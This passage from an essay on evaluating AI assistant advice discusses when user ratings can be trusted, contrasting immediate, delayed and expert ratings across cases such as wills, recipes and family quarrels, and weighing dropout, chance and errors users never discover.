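| At once | A short sum, or code with thorough tests. The immediate rating is enough, or a checkable result can replace it. | A wedding speech or a message to a former partner. Ask again after the user has lived with it, and offer reports from others beforehand. |
| Later | A television or a recipe. Reveal the facts before the rating, simulate them if they are on record, or wait until the user has tried it. | Paying off a mortgage or moving to another city. Check the facts first, then ask again after some months whether the advice was sound. |
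| Never, for most users | A clause in a will or a tax rule. Have an expert check a sample, because no amount of waiting will help. | Advice about a family quarrel that turns on what a sister was thinking. Have experts look for claims that go beyond the evidence, and collect repeated reports from users and a comparison group. |

The bottom right cell, advice about a quarrel, is the hardest. Experts disagree about such advice, users can't confirm it, and their feelings about the quarrel may change for reasons unrelated to the assistant. Even with both remedies, a developer would be unsure whether the advice was good. If the assistant says it has heard only one side, users can judge that statement immediately.

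### Could one later rating fix both?

A company might object that there is no need to separate the two causes. A user who rates an answer three months later has usually seen how it turned out and knows how she feels about it. Her rating then corrects for both causes in the right proportions, without anyone having to work out how much each contributed or hire an expert to check the answer. It also rests on her own experience instead of an expert's opinion. The objection is largely right for recipes, televisions and directions to a trailhead, where the facts come out within days and one later rating is probably the best value a developer can get.

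The case for asking users to rate help later is less convincing when the results are slow or hidden, partly because of the effort involved. An immediate rating takes a click, while a later one means finding the user again, reminding her what the assistant said, and keeping a record of a conversation that she may prefer the company to delete. A long delay also makes the rating less useful, since within a year the developer may have replaced the model that gave the advice.

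Dropout grows with the delay. Luettgau and colleagues lost few participants within three weeks, but *Living with AI Companions* (2026) retained only 37.1% of its 1,182 participants, all chatbot users, after about a year. A quarter of those who stayed in the study had stopped using chatbots altogether, so a company that surveyed only its current customers would have missed them.

Waiting longer to ask for a rating also leaves more time for luck to affect the outcome. In Luettgau and colleagues' study, roughly 6% to 8% of participants got worse on short tests of depression and anxiety over two to three weeks, whether they had discussed a serious problem or their hobbies. Some of those who had asked for advice might reasonably have blamed it, but it probably wasn't responsible, because the hobby group got worse at a similar rate.

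Errors that nobody discovers are the most serious problem, because money can't solve it. Even if a company paid every user to reply and averaged out their luck over millions of ratings, a user who didn't know their will was invalid would still give it five stars.

Developers can reduce some of these costs by watching what people do. Kongsilp suggests learning from returned products, cancelled bookings and repeated requests, which don't require a survey and aren't distorted by politeness. But people keep disappointing products when returning them is a nuisance, and some things, such as a will, can't be returned. A sensible compromise is to use cheap later signals for most help and pay experts to check a random sample of the answers that users can't judge. The sample also shows how many errors the later ratings miss.

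### Who may overrule a rating

Each remedy can lead someone to set aside a user's sincere rating. When the user lacked a fact, as the shopper did, anyone who can show her the evidence, expert or not, may correct her, and she can confirm the correction by rating again.

An expert has authority only within their field. A lawyer can tell the woman with the will that her clause won't pass the house to her nephew, but not whether he deserves it. Chi and colleagues' clinical raters have a harder task, because they need some view of a user's sister before they can fault a reply for agreeing that she is cruel. Chi and colleagues accept that such agreement can be right when others have treated the user unfairly, and suggest asking whether the reply presents an uncertain interpretation as settled, which an outsider can judge from the text alone.

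Some users will see the evidence and still approve of the false answer. A developer can leave their ratings out of the training data because the assistant also talks to other people, who want the truth, and because false answers can endanger third parties. For example, a man who is wrongly assured that his neighbors are spying on him may harm them. But the developer can't claim that the users who gave these ratings really wanted them left out.

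No one else has as much standing as the user to judge his feelings. A psychologist knows how far people misjudge their feelings on average, but not how far a particular user does. If seven in ten people regret sending a certain kind of message, he may be one of the other three. The assistant can still tell him the figure and then write the message if he wants it. His next rating will remain his own judgment, but it will rest on a better forecast of how he will feel.

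A user can also decide in advance which of their ratings should count. An app could offer the option "ask me again in a month and use that answer". Without such a choice, it isn't obvious that the later rating should count more, because using the product may have changed the user's tastes, as daily personal conversations did in Shi and colleagues' study of ChatGPT.

A developer that chose which rating to count after seeing both would be tempted to pick the one that made its product look better. It should therefore decide which rating counts for each kind of help before it sees either.
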